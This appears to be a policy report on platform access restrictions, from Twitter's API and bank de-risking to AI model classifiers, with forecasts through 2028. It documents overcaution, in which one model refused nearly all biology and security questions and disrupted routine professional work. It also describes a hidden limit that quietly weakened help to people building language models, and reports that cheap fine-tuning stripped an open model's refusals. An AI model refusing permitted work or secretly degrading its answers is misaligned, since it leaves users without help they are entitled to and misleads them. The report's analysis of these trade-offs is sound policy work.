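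In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2024) found 27,453 studies published between 2006 and 2023 that used Twitter data. The annual number rose every year until 2023, when it fell by 13%. Twitter's API prices probably caused only part of that fall, because papers often take a year or more to appear and many of those published in 2023 must have used data collected earlier. Interest in tweets about the pandemic was also fading. Murtfeldt and colleagues expected a larger decline once the old data ran out.

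### Small developers

A fixed fee is hardest on the smallest companies. Google's yearly security assessment for apps that stored Gmail data cost at least $15,000, whatever the app earned. At that minimum, an app with 2,000 subscribers paying $10 a year would have spent three-quarters of its income on the assessment, while one with 200,000 subscribers would have spent less than 1%.

The number of products that closed because of the Gmail rules is unknown. Even some larger services cut back. IFTTT, which lets people connect apps, dropped most of its Gmail functions in March 2019 because keeping them would have required major changes to its systems. Google later divided the assessment into tiers, and some developers have since paid less than $1,000.

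Developers can also lose money they have already received. The makers of the Twitter apps Tweetbot and Twitterrific had sold subscriptions a year in advance. When Twitter cut them off in January 2023, they owed customers refunds on a large part of that income and asked them to waive the refunds. Christian Selig expected refunds for Apollo, his Reddit app, to cost about $250,000. The platforms had known these developers for years, and better proof of good conduct would not have saved their apps, because Twitter had banned apps of that kind and Reddit had charged more than they could afford.

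### Exporters and charities

The strongest evidence of harm to third parties comes from banking. In *Broken Relationships* (2023), Borchert, De Haas, Kirschenmann and Schultz studied firms in emerging Europe whose local banks had lost accounts at large foreign banks. A furniture maker whose bank can no longer receive dollars may lose an American buyer, even if nobody suspects either of them of anything.

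Firms whose banks lost their foreign partners exported less afterwards than firms whose banks kept them. Some stopped exporting altogether and others sold less abroad. Domestic sales replaced only part of the lost exports, so the firms' total revenue and employment fell. National trade figures showed a similar pattern.

This design is much better than a survey of complaints because it includes firms that never complained and shows what happened to similar firms over the same period. Its main weakness is that foreign banks did not choose at random which banks to drop. If they dropped banks that were already in trouble, those banks' customers might have done worse anyway. The study also measures only the harm from the closures, so it can't show whether they prevented enough money laundering to justify that harm.

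Charities that work abroad have similar difficulties, partly because they often send money to places that banks consider risky. The Charity and Security Network's *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017) surveyed a random sample of 305 of them. Two-thirds had had trouble with banks, and about 15% had trouble constantly or regularly. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, reported by 37%, while 10% reported being refused an account and 6% reported having one closed. Smaller charities were more likely to report delays, higher fees and closures.

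The survey's random sample makes it more reliable than a collection of stories. Still, the network campaigns on this issue, the charities described their own experience, and a transfer can be late for ordinary reasons. The most worrying result is that 42% of the charities said they carried cash when they couldn't send money through a bank. Police can trace bank transfers but usually not cash, so in these cases the rules against terrorist financing made money harder to follow.

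### Users of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's cautious classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Even when the average is low, a few people can bear a heavy burden. If biologists account for 20 of every 1,000 sessions and the classifiers interrupt all 20, the average is only 2%, but biologists can't rely on the model at all.

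Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Opus therefore correctly answered about 38% of the questions.

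That result suggests that the classifiers were very broad, but also that a block sometimes did little harm, since Opus could answer many of the questions correctly. Blocks affected API customers more, because they got no answer unless they had switched on the fallback to Opus. Long tasks may suffer more too. In another test, Fable passed 22.8% of the long tasks it completed alone, but the pass rate was 17.6% when Opus took over part or all of the work. The two sets contained different tasks, so some of that gap may be due to differences in difficulty.

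Professionals reported the same problem. In *Fable is not a useful model* (2026), Patro describes asking Fable to plan the translation of an existing genetics program, salmon, into another programming language. The classifiers rejected the request at once, and Patro later completed the new version. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable's safeguards diverted routine work on responding to attacks. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* (2026) reports that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. These are individual accounts, but they fit the testers' results.

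#### A limit that users could not see

Andrew Ng criticised Anthropic's secret limit on help with developing language models. Anthropic disclosed the limit in one paragraph of a 319-page document, according to Fortune (2026). It expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and made it visible within 48 hours.

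Few people were affected, but a hidden limit can harm each of them more than an open refusal would. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, but one who unknowingly gets weakened code won't know to switch or appeal, and might abandon a good training method after seeing it fail.

#### Fewer blocks since August

In August Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, which cut fallbacks to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85% in its tests. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change mainly helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

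Fable 5.1 followed in September, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Some of that improvement came from a rule change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the model could now look for software flaws, which the earlier safeguards had prevented. It still would not write programs to exploit them.

In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives reductions of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. These figures count all blocks, including correct ones, so a company could also lower them by letting more attackers through. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

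### Why most blocked requests are honest

Most of the requests that Fable 5.2 stopped blocking were probably honest, because malicious requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests and 10,000 of them (0.1%) are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block 9,500 malicious requests and 99,900 honest ones, so about 91% of the requests it blocked would be honest.

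Reducing the error rate helps many people without changing this basic pattern:

| Honest requests wrongly blocked | Number of honest requests blocked | Number of malicious requests blocked | Honest share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,900 | 9,500 | 91% |
| 0.45% | 44,955 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 9,500 | 51% |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.45% spares almost 55,000 honest requests and halves the total number of blocks, but five of every six blocked requests are still honest. The company would have to cut the error rate below 0.1% before most blocked requests were abusive. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises in any search for something rare.

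A classifier can be worth using even if most of the requests it blocks are honest. If each mistaken block wastes $1 of someone's time, the 99,900 mistakes cost $99,900. The classifier is worth using if the malicious requests it stops would have done an average of more than about $10.50 of harm. An attack on a hospital would do far more harm than that, though a phishing email might well do less.

The calculation also assumes that a blocked attacker gives up. If another model will do the same work, as with the code in Amazon's test of Fable, the block prevents little harm, but honest users still lose time.

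### The harm prevented

Anthropic's case for blocking is strongest in biology. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic said it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay it for everyone by weeks or months. Biologists were arguably better off having Fable for other work than not having it at all.

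Suppose the broad classifier wrongly blocked 10 million biology questions at a cost of $2 each, for a total of $20 million. If a deliberate outbreak would cost $1 trillion, the classifier would break even if it reduced the chance of such an outbreak by 1 in 50,000. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so the same argument could justify almost any restriction on biology, including a useless one.

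The loss is also more than $2 a question if the classifier delays a vaccine or a drug. Anthropic considers biology and medicine AI's greatest opportunity to do good. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so some of the most valuable requests closely resemble the most dangerous ones. A company can still test part of its argument by having independent experts check whether the blocked answers are unavailable elsewhere and whether people can get around the classifier.

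In cybersecurity the evidence should be better, because attacks are common and investigators can study them afterwards.

### Testers and customers outside the United States

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, at first only to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic did not give the model to the UK's AI Security Institute before the release, the first time it had left the institute out. The institute had not lost access to American models in general, since it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same week, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Business Matters, 2026).

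Later that month, the White House asked both companies to hold back their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report based on unnamed sources and cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic wrote in September that it was working with the US government to extend Mythos 5.1 to foreign partners. This suggests that the government also influenced the first exclusion, though neither side has confirmed it.

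The AI Security Institute is part of the British government and had tested earlier versions of the model, so it had no difficulty proving who it was or why it wanted access. Its exclusion from the Mythos models also harmed people outside Britain, because the public lost an independent check on what Anthropic said about its own product. The exclusion seems to have been brief. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which the institute published on 2 December, draws on its pre-release tests of models, including a version of Mythos 5.2.

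### Whether proof of legitimacy protected people

Some of the costs fell on honest people who could not easily show they were honest. A small charity has fewer staff than a large one to answer a bank's questions, and the bank earns less from its account. Independent security researchers can apply for only the lowest of Anthropic's three cybersecurity tiers, however skilled they are. Journalists who used Graph Search had no ethics board to vouch for them.

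In many other cases, better proof would have made no difference. The furniture maker in the banking example could have opened its books to an auditor and still lost its buyer, because the foreign bank dropped the local bank without ever looking at the furniture maker. Apollo's developer was already well known but faced a large bill. Patro's profession was public, but the classifier had no way to take into account who made the request.

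How much the restrictions hurt an organisation depended more on its size than on its ability to prove it was legitimate. Large organisations can pay for an assessment, wait for a decision or negotiate an exception, as the Royal Bank of Canada did with Facebook. But being large doesn't help when a company or government restricts access by nationality, as the UK institute found.

### Which remedies helped

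A more accurate classifier is the remedy with the clearest measured effect. Anthropic's August update helped people without requiring them to apply for anything, which matters because someone with a single question about a lab result will not fill in a form. The update helped professional biologists much less, as Anthropic still considered their requests dual-use.

Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government for life sciences researchers, and it had enrolled its first participants by September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the program as recently expanded and open to applications from organisations. The numbers of applicants, refusals and approved researchers at small institutions would show whether it reaches more than a small, favoured group.

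Anthropic also addressed a problem caused by data retention rather than blocked questions. At launch, it kept everyone's Fable 5 requests and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to conduct its official evaluation because doing so would have exposed its secret questions. Anthropic has since designed a system in which business customers store the records themselves, and in September it let eligible customers use the model without any retention until that system was ready.

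Grants and special research programmes have a mixed record. In 2018 Facebook promised academics data about elections through Social Science One. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher who had signed the letter by Bruns, noticed that figures Facebook had supplied did not match others it had published. Facebook had mistakenly left out about half of its American users. Researchers had spent months or years on the faulty data, and most could not have detected the error because Facebook controlled the only complete copy.

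Appeals are particularly useful when an automated check is wrong. The people who lost Daybreak Blue through OpenAI's faulty checks in August had no appeal, so they had to wait for OpenAI to notice. Appeals take staff time, but they reveal errors that the company can correct for everyone.

Reducing the bank's risk may help charities more than collecting further documents. In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes, and the US Treasury issued similar exemptions. A bank that handles an aid payment now has less reason to fear a penalty, although it still earns little from a small charity's account.

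In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and disclose problems responsibly, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts for testing that breaks the ordinary rules. Software companies make similar promises to people who report security flaws. Longpre and colleagues doubted that companies' own research programmes were enough, because a company can choose researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. They suggested that independent bodies, such as universities, decide who qualifies, and that companies explain suspensions and hear appeals.

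An independent body could judge a student's or journalist's application on the project's merits, which would address Bruns's worry about famous universities. It would also need to monitor researchers after approval, because Kogan's project might have looked acceptable at the start. The proposal protects a researcher's account but does not relax the classifiers, so someone testing whether Fable gives dangerous advice about viruses would also need access to a version that answers such questions.

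Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act goes further than a voluntary promise by requiring large platforms such as X to give qualifying researchers access to data, but it gives researchers no similar right to use a restricted AI model.

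## Whether earlier platforms are a guide to AI models, and what they predict

Card networks, messaging services and cloud hosts are better guides to AI access than Facebook or Twitter. Like AI companies, they sell a service that honest and malicious customers use in much the same way, and they often give some customers more access than others instead of removing a function for everyone. But two features of AI have no close precedent among the earlier platforms. AI companies restrict models because of harm that hasn't happened yet, and a customer who dislikes the restrictions can download a rival model and keep it.

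### The case for the comparison

A company that lets strangers build what they choose on its platform can't list the harmful uses in advance. Travis CI learned about cryptocurrency mining from what people did with general-purpose access, and OpenAI learned about the abuse in AI Dungeon the same way.

AI companies also share the problem of dual-use requests with earlier platforms. A company can't tell the purpose of some Facebook searches, or of many questions about software flaws, from the request alone, so it has to look at the customer. Amazon asks new email customers what they plan to send, and Anthropic asks security firms for credentials.

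Developers who build on one company's model can lose it as suddenly as the makers of Tweetbot lost Twitter. Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5 in one evening. But these developers usually depend less on their supplier, because they can often switch to another model, while Tweetbot was useless without Twitter. DoorDash told congressional investigators that it could replace the Chinese models in most of its uses almost immediately, but that replacing one that was part of a larger system could take six months, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

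Outside pressure works in a similar way. A game developer on itch.io has no contract with Mastercard, and an engineer at a bank that used Fable had no dealings with the Commerce Department. Both could lose access because of a decision by an organisation they couldn't appeal to.

### The case against it

Facebook could give an app someone's photos or withhold them, but it couldn't see what the app did with them. An AI company handles every request and can refuse one answer while giving the next, so it can impose much narrower restrictions than Facebook had to. In practice the difference is smaller, because Fable's first classifiers blocked almost all biology questions, and an attacker can split a plan into steps that each look harmless.

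Model access also began closed, but from 2021 developers could sign up freely, and they built products on that basis before the identity checks of 2025. Dixon's "bait-and-switch" therefore fits ordinary API access better than Claude Mythos Preview, where it doesn't apply because the public never had the model.

AI companies have a financial reason to keep customers who pay for each request, which Facebook lacked with most of its developers, but this protects customers only roughly in proportion to how much they pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) estimates that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses. If 10,000 customers paid $100 million a year in that proportion, the top 100 would pay an average of $800,000 each and the rest about $2,000. If each customer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5 million loss, the average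 loss would be $5,000 per customer, so the company would keep the large customers and might drop the small ones.

The most important difference between earlier platforms and AI models is the harm that companies fear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that other dangerous industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. An AI company can't sensibly wait for someone to make a biological weapon before it restricts help with making one. Platforms that restricted access in response to scandals are therefore a poor guide to how an AI company will behave if it acts on the results of its own tests.

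But acting on tests gives the company a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. An outsider therefore can't predict from these policies which test result will lead to a restriction.

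### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

A downloadable model undermines a restriction only if it can do what the restricted model does. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks the gap between the best open and closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) report tests by British and American government institutes. All three compare the open model's release date with that of an older closed model that performs about as well.

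| Estimate | What it measured | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | Overall ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability of the best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
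| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lower estimates of the gap in overall ability may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The Chinese company Z.ai rated the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a secret software test.

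AISI found that the gap for hacking was between six and ten months during most of 2025 and had since narrowed. Epoch AI's October estimate is slightly longer than AISI's, but the two use different tests, so the difference doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how long restricting a model can delay wider access to similar capabilities. On a test of turning flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, scored 32%, according to CAISI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says an American AI company reported in September that Z.ai's newest model built complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The company had an interest in publicizing the dangers of a Chinese rival, but Epoch AI's estimate is roughly consistent with its claim.

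Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in April, so defenders had about five months before anyone could download a similar model. That is enough time for a software company to fix a flaw and release an update, but far too little for a hospital that needs two years to replace old equipment.

Once a model is public, its maker can't restore the limits that others remove. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committee's report says an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Only one person has to pay this if they share the altered copy. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

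Criminals also seem to be using such models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that someone used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October.

### How widely American companies use them

Estimates of American use range from 6% to 62% because they measure different things. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* uses spending records from Ramp's business customers. In June 2026, 5.8% of the customers that spent money on AI paid for a service offering many companies' models, including open and Chinese ones. The July figure was 6.1%, according to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026).

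The higher figures count tokens, the small pieces of text that models process:

- On OpenRouter, a marketplace popular with developers, Chinese models handled 58% of American firms' tokens by mid-July, according to Fortune (2026).
- At Vercel, another company that passes requests to many models, open-weight models' share rose from 28% in late June to 62% in late August. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against treating this as a share of the whole market.
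- Among business users of the data company Databricks, the share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, as Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports.

Token counts overstate how much of their budgets customers spend on cheap models. Suppose a company sends 1 million tokens to a model that costs $10 per million and 9 million to one that costs $0.50 per million. The cheaper model handles 90% of the tokens but accounts for 31% of the spending.

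Spending records have the opposite weakness, because a downloaded model may cost nothing. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for its Qwen models, but runs customised versions of them on American servers. They help with about 80,000 customer exchanges a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

More developers try open models than rely on them. In SlashData's May 2026 global survey of developers adding AI to their products, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. But only 51% of the open-model users ran them in finished products, compared with 63% of the closed-model users.

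Together, the figures suggest that open-weight models now do a lot of routine work at companies that use AI heavily, but that most American businesses buy little or no access to them.

### Whether restrictions have moved users

There is little sign so far that restrictions caused this growth. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter before that month's directive. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) attributes the shift mainly to price, since most corporate work doesn't need the best model.

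Ramp's figures cover the months before and after Fable's suspension. The share of businesses paying for multi-model services, which offer many companies' models, rose by 1.3 percentage points between January and June, or about 0.26 points a month, and by 0.3 points in July. Anthropic's share of businesses grew in both June and July, even though its best public model was unavailable for more than half of June. Of the businesses that used multi-model services in June, 96.4% were also customers of OpenAI or Anthropic, so they were mostly adding suppliers rather than leaving the two companies.

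Some companies moved work away from closed models. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters replaced Claude with a model based on Qwen for some document review, and that the legal software company Harvey built a model on Kimi K3. Harvey had previously customised closed models. Thomson Reuters gave cost and specialisation as its reasons, and the limits on hacking and biology were not aimed at either company's legal work.

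These figures are a weak test of whether the people most affected by the restrictions have switched to other models. Security work is a small part of all AI use, so thousands of security researchers could switch without changing Ramp's totals. The model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A survey of security teams about which models they use and whether refusals influenced that choice would be much better evidence.

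Z.ai tried to profit from the June directive by advertising that nobody could suddenly withdraw its open model. Customers can keep a copy they have already downloaded, but they may not get the next version. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. If Chinese companies charge more once American customers depend on them, they will follow the life cycle that Dixon described for Twitter and Facebook.

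### How the explanations fit 2025 and 2026

The main restrictions of these two years give each explanation some support:

| Restriction | What came before it | Whom or what it limited | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's identity check, April 2025 | A dispute with DeepSeek over copying | Organisations that had not proved their identity | OpenAI applied it to more products |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, September 2025 | No single incident | Companies with majority owners in China or other unsupported countries | No known change |
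| OpenAI's limits on GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI's capability tests | Hacking requests | OpenAI widened its programme for vetted users |
| Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's capability tests | Everyone outside a chosen group | Anthropic released a similar model with classifiers in June |
| Anthropic's limit on developing language models, June 2026 | No known incident | People building competing models | Anthropic disclosed the limit and kept it |
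| The Commerce Department's directive, June 2026 | A report of a way round Fable's safeguards | Foreign nationals | The department lifted it after 18 days |

#### Incidents or capability tests

The limits on hacking came after tests and the identity checks after copying. Anthropic also tightened some of its verification after the copying it disclosed in February 2026. None of the six restrictions followed a known attack on the public.

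AI companies acted against copying once it hurt them, much as GitLab and Travis CI acted against the cryptocurrency mining they were paying for. The abuse explanation can also account for AI companies' early action on hacking, because it allows for companies acting on good evidence that misuse is coming. A company that expects to be blamed for a large attack would also act early, so liability may have contributed.

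#### Dangerous uses or rivals

The limits on hacking and biology fall on dangerous uses, and they did not stop Anthropic from giving Mythos Preview to a rival, Google.

The commercial explanation better fits the limit on developing language models and OpenAI's identity check, and it partly fits Anthropic's ownership rule.

The liability explanation best fits the exclusion of whole nationalities. Anthropic had no commercial reason to cut off its own foreign employees, and it disputed that the danger justified the directive.

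#### Age

So far, companies seem to have widened access to models because of competition and better screening, rather than because the models got older. Open-weight models add to that competition.

Anthropic let individuals apply for access to Mythos models in October, weeks after a report that Z.ai's model had caught up with Mythos Preview. Competition and better screening explain that decision equally well. Competition will be the better explanation if a company relaxes its limits soon after an open model catches up, without adding any new safeguard.

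### Predictions through 2028

These predictions are inferences from a small number of cases, most of them chosen because access had narrowed, so the percentages are rough judgements. If investigators traced a catastrophic attack to an AI model, most of the predicted restrictions would become more likely and most of the predicted relaxations less likely.

#### Identity checks at sign-up

By the end of 2028, both OpenAI and Anthropic will require an identity document or proof of a registered business before a new API customer can use their most capable public model (65% likely). Phone carriers and Google both moved from anonymous sign-up to registration after simpler measures failed to stop repeat offenders. AI companies face the same problem with people who copy their models, and the government is pressing them to deal with it. In an April 2026 memo, the White House warned of "industrial-scale"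 copying through proxy accounts, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

The prediction fails if a new customer can still use either company's best public model with only an email address, a phone number and a payment card.

Document checks on every model are much less likely. At least one of the two companies will still sell a weaker model through its API without asking for documents (85%), because customers who only want cheap summaries can easily get them from an open-weight model instead.

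Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a similar pattern in which people could use weak models anonymously, stronger models would require identity checks, and only vetted organisations could use the strongest. They want independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes to set the tiers, but companies will more likely keep setting their own, as card networks and app stores did.

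#### Wider release of older restricted capabilities

By the end of 2027, OpenAI will probably (60%) let people who have only Daybreak Blue, its tier for ordinary defensive work, use GPT-6 Astra with fewer refusals. If open-weight models keep trailing by as much as they do now, they should have matched Astra's hacking ability by then, and OpenAI would gain little by withholding it from people whose identity it has checked. Readers can check the prediction against OpenAI's published table of what each tier allows. The prediction would also fail if OpenAI retired Astra first, which could well happen, since it plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API less than a year after launch.

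Release to people without security vetting is less likely, with about a 35% chance that OpenAI or Anthropic will let ordinary customers use a new model to write working attacks on published flaws by the end of 2028. Open models already allow this. GLM-5.2, for example, never refused such work in CAISI's tests. But a company gets little extra revenue from allowing it and could get much of the blame for an attack. Earlier platforms also tended to add exceptions for approved users and keep the general limit, as Google did with text messages. This forecast would prove too pessimistic if either company published a change to its safeguards that allowed such work and an outside test confirmed it.

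#### Access by nationality

There is a 60% chance that a US law or regulation in force at the end of 2028 will expressly restrict remote use of at least some AI models by customers in China or companies with Chinese owners. The House has already passed a bill that would allow such controls, and the November rule on renting out chips applies to companies whose ultimate parent is in China. Anthropic already has its own ownership rule, so at least one AI company is willing to apply this kind of test.

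A second order cutting off foreigners of every nationality for more than 30 days is unlikely (10%), because the first one cut off Americans too and the government soon withdrew it. It is more likely that customers in allied countries will get the newest models a few weeks late, because officials can ask for a delay informally, as they reportedly did with the UK's testers.

#### Resale and products for customers

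Anthropic currently lets approved security firms deliver finished results to their customers, but not products that let those customers send their own requests to a model with relaxed safeguards. It will probably accept some of these products by the end of 2027 (65%).

Card networks and phone carriers faced the same choice. They let intermediaries serve customers the networks didn't deal with directly, and made the intermediaries responsible for checking them. Mastercard can fine a bank for a merchant's sales, and T-Mobile charges messaging companies for phishing by their customers. Anthropic could likewise require a security firm to identify its customers, keep records and risk losing its own access. Anthropic would also gain revenue from companies that can't use a model directly. The prediction will have failed if Anthropic's rules still exclude all such products on 31 December 2027.

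Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will permit anonymous resale of its restricted models by the end of 2028 (95% likely). According to Anthropic, resellers ran the fraudulent accounts that Chinese companies used to copy Claude, so anonymous resale threatens both its safeguards and its business. The forecast is wrong if either company publishes a policy permitting such resale by then.

#### Research access

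There is an 85% chance that no law in force in the United States or the European Union by the end of 2028 will let qualifying academics compel a company to give them access to a restricted AI model. The EU's rules on non-public platform data are the best precedent, but vetted researchers could not use them until October 2025, more than seven years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Lawmakers would also have to decide how researchers could safely test a model that helps with attacks or dangerous biology. Toh and Jain propose requiring access for auditors and outside testers in their middle and top tiers, but no government has adopted the proposal. The prediction is wrong if such a law lets an ordinary academic who does not work for a government apply for access and requires the company to comply.

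AI companies will probably start more voluntary programmes for researchers but disclose little about whom they reject. There is about a 25% chance that, by the end of 2028, OpenAI or Anthropic will publish both how many researchers applied and how many it refused. Companies have little reason to publish figures that critics could use to accuse them of favouring friendly institutions.

#### Rules for open-weight models

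The US government will bar Chinese open-weight models from most federal systems or federal contract work by the end of 2028 (75%). *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committee's report recommends this and a ban in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Government purchasing is also the easiest place to start, because officials can set conditions for their suppliers without finding every copy of a model. The prediction fails if no such binding rule covers most federal agencies by then, even if individual agencies impose their own bans.

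The United States is unlikely to impose a general ban on private companies using Chinese open-weight models (15% probability). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it. In a letter quoted by Eastern Mirror, even the committee chairmen most worried about these models favoured American alternatives and "appropriately tailored safeguards" for high-risk uses. Airbnb and DoorDash already depend on such models, and the highest-ranked American open model was tenth in the ranking the committee used. A law or order forbidding ordinary commercial use would prove this forecast wrong.

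If the government wants to limit open-weight models, it will probably pressure the companies that host them. It can't recall copies that people have downloaded, but cloud providers and model-sharing sites are easy to find and can remove a model quickly, much as banks could cut off merchants during Operation Choke Point. There is about a 35% chance that a binding US rule will make such companies remove or limit access to at least one open-weight model by the end of 2028. The August framework leaves out open-weight models, so such a rule would be a clear change of policy. It would affect companies that rent computers to run these models far more than it would affect attackers who already have a copy.
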